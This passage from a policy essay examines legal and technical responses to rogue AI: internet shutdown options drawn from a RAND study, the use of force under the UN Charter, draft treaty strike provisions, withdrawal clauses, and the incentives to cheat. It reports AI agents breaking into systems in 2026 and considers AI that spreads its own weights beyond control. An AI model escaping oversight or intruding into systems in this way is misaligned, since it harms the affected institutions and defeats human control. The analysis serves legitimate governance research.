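The financial comparison therefore holds for a small country that attracts developers by having no rules, a kind of country the FATF handles routinely. It holds for the United States and China only if they choose to join. Trager thinks they probably would, especially if their trading partners did. Both have some reason to join. He reports that agents from the Chinese company Tencent have also broken into systems, and that the American government has been among the victims of AI agents. As members, however, both would help write the standards and could object to being listed themselves.

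### Cutting network links

Sometimes a system needs to be disconnected urgently, whoever is to blame. The operator can unplug its data centre, the operator's government can order it to do so, or other countries can block the traffic, which the International Telecommunication Union's rules allow. These measures would probably have been enough in 2026, since no developer has reported that a model copied its own weights to outside computers.

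Compliance by states and companies would not be enough to deal with an AI system that had spread to computers around the world. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do quickly and alone if such a system threatened humanity or the government's survival.

| Option | What it would take | Why it might fail |
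|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that direct internet traffic | Control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of them probably outside the United States | The AI might find routes through smaller networks |
| Shut down the servers at the root of the domain name system | Control of the 12 organisations that run them, nine of them based in the United States | Stored copies would work for about a day, and the AI could use numerical addresses |
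| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and key groups of cables to disrupt most traffic | Satellites and private links would remain |
| Set off nuclear explosions at high altitude to damage electronics | Roughly 50 to 100 explosions for an area the size of the mainland United States | Buildings shield equipment, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack |
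| Release programs that compete with the AI for computing power or hunt it down | Tools that are still speculative | The tools might themselves escape control |

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is reliable. Shutting down the internet could contain the AI but not remove it, and people would then have to fight it without the internet. Vermeer expects local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, to work better where authorities can identify specific targets.

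These technical doubts also weaken the legal case. Sabotaging an exchange in Frankfurt would violate Germany's sovereignty on almost any view, and blowing it up would be a use of force. The United States might plead necessity, but it would have to show that no other measure could work and that the shutdown would not seriously harm essential interests such as Germany's hospitals and power supply. This would be very difficult to show for a measure that might not stop the AI.

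Cutting undersea cables would also undermine efforts to protect them. Opderbeck (2026) discusses treating cable sabotage as piracy or as a threat to the peace. A government that cut cables to stop an AI could expect others to use the same excuse for sabotage.

Vermeer recommends that countries plan together before a crisis. Governments could agree in advance which exchanges to disconnect, who may give the order and how long the disconnection lasts. Their consent would also solve much of the legal problem, because a state that has agreed to a disconnection cannot complain that its sovereignty was violated.

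### Armed force

*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, published in October on the blog Future of Citizenship (2026), asks how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. The most important treaty here is the UN Charter, which prohibits force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack.

None of the 2026 break-ins came close to an armed attack, a term the International Court of Justice reserves for the gravest uses of force. If an agent shut down hospitals across a country and killed hundreds of people, the effects might be grave enough to qualify, but it would be unclear whether anyone had attacked if no human had intended the harm. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan, 2026) therefore concentrates on intention and causation.

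States disagree about whether the victim could strike a data centre in a country that had not ordered the attack. The United States and some other governments accept self-defence against private attackers if the country they operate from is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, but many states reject this doctrine. Terranova (2023) suggests removing the word "unable". For AI, that would protect a government that was honestly trying to stop an agent but had not yet succeeded. The victim would then have to rely on that government's cooperation, which is usually the better course anyway, since bombing a data centre is hardly necessary if its owner is willing to switch it off.

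*A Tentative Draft* would permit force much earlier. A party with credible evidence that anyone was developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These would be a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. That party would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and could not use the action to take territory or change a government. *A Tentative Draft* bases this on the right of self-defence, and argues that the speed and scale of the threat may require acting first.

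Existing law does not support the argument that a state may use force in self-defence to stop a training run. Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and states that accept earlier action usually require the attack to be imminent. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to build weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. A training run is even further from an attack than a reactor is.

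The draft also presumes that anyone training above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Some open-weight models from 2025 exceeded those limits several times over. If another company trained such a model in a country outside the treaty, any party to the treaty could claim a right to bomb the data centre. The agency's council would review the decision only afterwards.

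Parties might be able to consent to such strikes on their own territory, but they cannot consent for a country that never joined. The Charter also overrides conflicting treaties. The drafters acknowledge that they are not well versed in international law. Their best reply is that a law requiring everyone to wait for superintelligence to attack is useless, because by then nobody could resist it. Anyone who shares that premise has a strong reason to change the law, but a government that acted on it today would still be breaking the law and might start a war. The draft does not list connecting an existing model to the internet as grounds for Protective Actions, so it would not permit a strike for that alone.

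### States that stay out or leave

A treaty cannot bind countries that stay out, but it can press them to join by restricting trade with them. *A Tentative Draft* would let only its parties own large groups of AI chips, and would normally forbid selling non-parties AI chips or the machines that make them. The Montreal Protocol used a milder version of this method by restricting trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside it, and every UN member eventually joined.

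The method depends on the suppliers taking part. Taiwan is the most important of them, but it cannot easily join a UN treaty because few governments recognise it as a state. A standards body like Trager's could include Taiwan more easily, since the FATF's regional group for Asia and the Pacific already does so under the name Chinese Taipei. Leading countries could also offer outsiders a share of AI's benefits, though *Treaty-Following AI* warns that enforcing such promises over time may be difficult.

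States may also want to leave a treaty. If it has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally lets a party withdraw only with the consent of all the other parties. The narrow exceptions include a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks this exception might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

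Most arms control treaties have an exit clause, usually for "extraordinary events" that threaten a country's supreme interests. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many states still do not accept that it has left.

Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal for a treaty that limits training. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so members would have time to stay ahead of an outsider that had begun building one. Both MIRI drafts require 12 months, during which the departing state must help ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI afterwards. The earlier draft requires it to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A government that has decided to race seems very unlikely to do this. Scher and colleagues mention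 placing key equipment in third countries beforehand, where others could confiscate or destroy it. That would be a more credible threat, but it would make the United States and China even less likely to sign.

Finke's reason for requiring four months' notice does not apply to a rule on connection, because a state can reconnect a model in seconds. Other countries would need the notice period to repair weak systems, and three or four months would still be reasonable. They would lose little by letting a state leave, since they could reconnect their own models just as quickly.

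### When cheating pays

A government can also stay in the treaty and violate it secretly. Finke argues that if the members cannot halt one another's AI development, the main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to a state's reputation. Whether that is enough to deter a state depends partly on how likely it is to get caught.

Suppose a government is considering letting a developer secretly train models with live internet access, while all other governments keep the rule. Keeping the rule is worth 10 points to it. Cheating is worth 14 if nobody notices, because the models improve faster, but only 2 if somebody does, because other countries then cut off chips. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth on average 14(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 14 − 12*p*. The government therefore does better by keeping the rule if *p* exceeds one third. If the penalty is milder, so that detected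 cheating is worth 8 points, *p* must exceed two thirds.

| Chance of detection | Keeping the rule | Cheating, severe penalty | Cheating, mild penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 12.8 | 13.4 |
| 30% | 10 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| 70% | 10 | 5.6 | 9.8 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that better detection can make up for weaker penalties only up to a point. A country powerful enough to still have 11 points after getting caught would do better by cheating even if detection were certain, which is the difficulty with blacklisting the United States or China.

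Longer violations are also easier to detect. If inspectors have an independent 10% chance of finding a secret link each month, they have a 72% chance of finding one that stays open all year. A link that is open for only an hour may never coincide with an inspection.

Babic and Wong compare the rivalry over AI to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag if they all cooperate, but any hunter who doubts the others does better to chase a hare alone. In the example, suppose undetected cheating is worth only 8 points, so nobody gains by cheating while the others comply. But if the others cheat, complying is worth 4 points and cheating is worth 6. Even without any penalty, a government should comply as long as it thinks the others are more likely than not to comply too. Inspections would help mainly by reassuring each government that the others are complying.

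A ban on live access during training may be closer to the stag hunt, because OpenAI has given up such access voluntarily, which suggests that it gives only a modest advantage. States and companies would be much more tempted to break a cap on training itself. Wagman points out that a company or state that slows down when its rival does not loses ground.

This reasoning applies to deliberate cheating, but as far as is known, nobody chose to let the agents out in 2026. Penalties can reduce such accidents only by making developers more careful. A developer has a good reason to run a safety check if it expects inspectors to notice when the check is skipped and expects the penalty to exceed the cost of the check.
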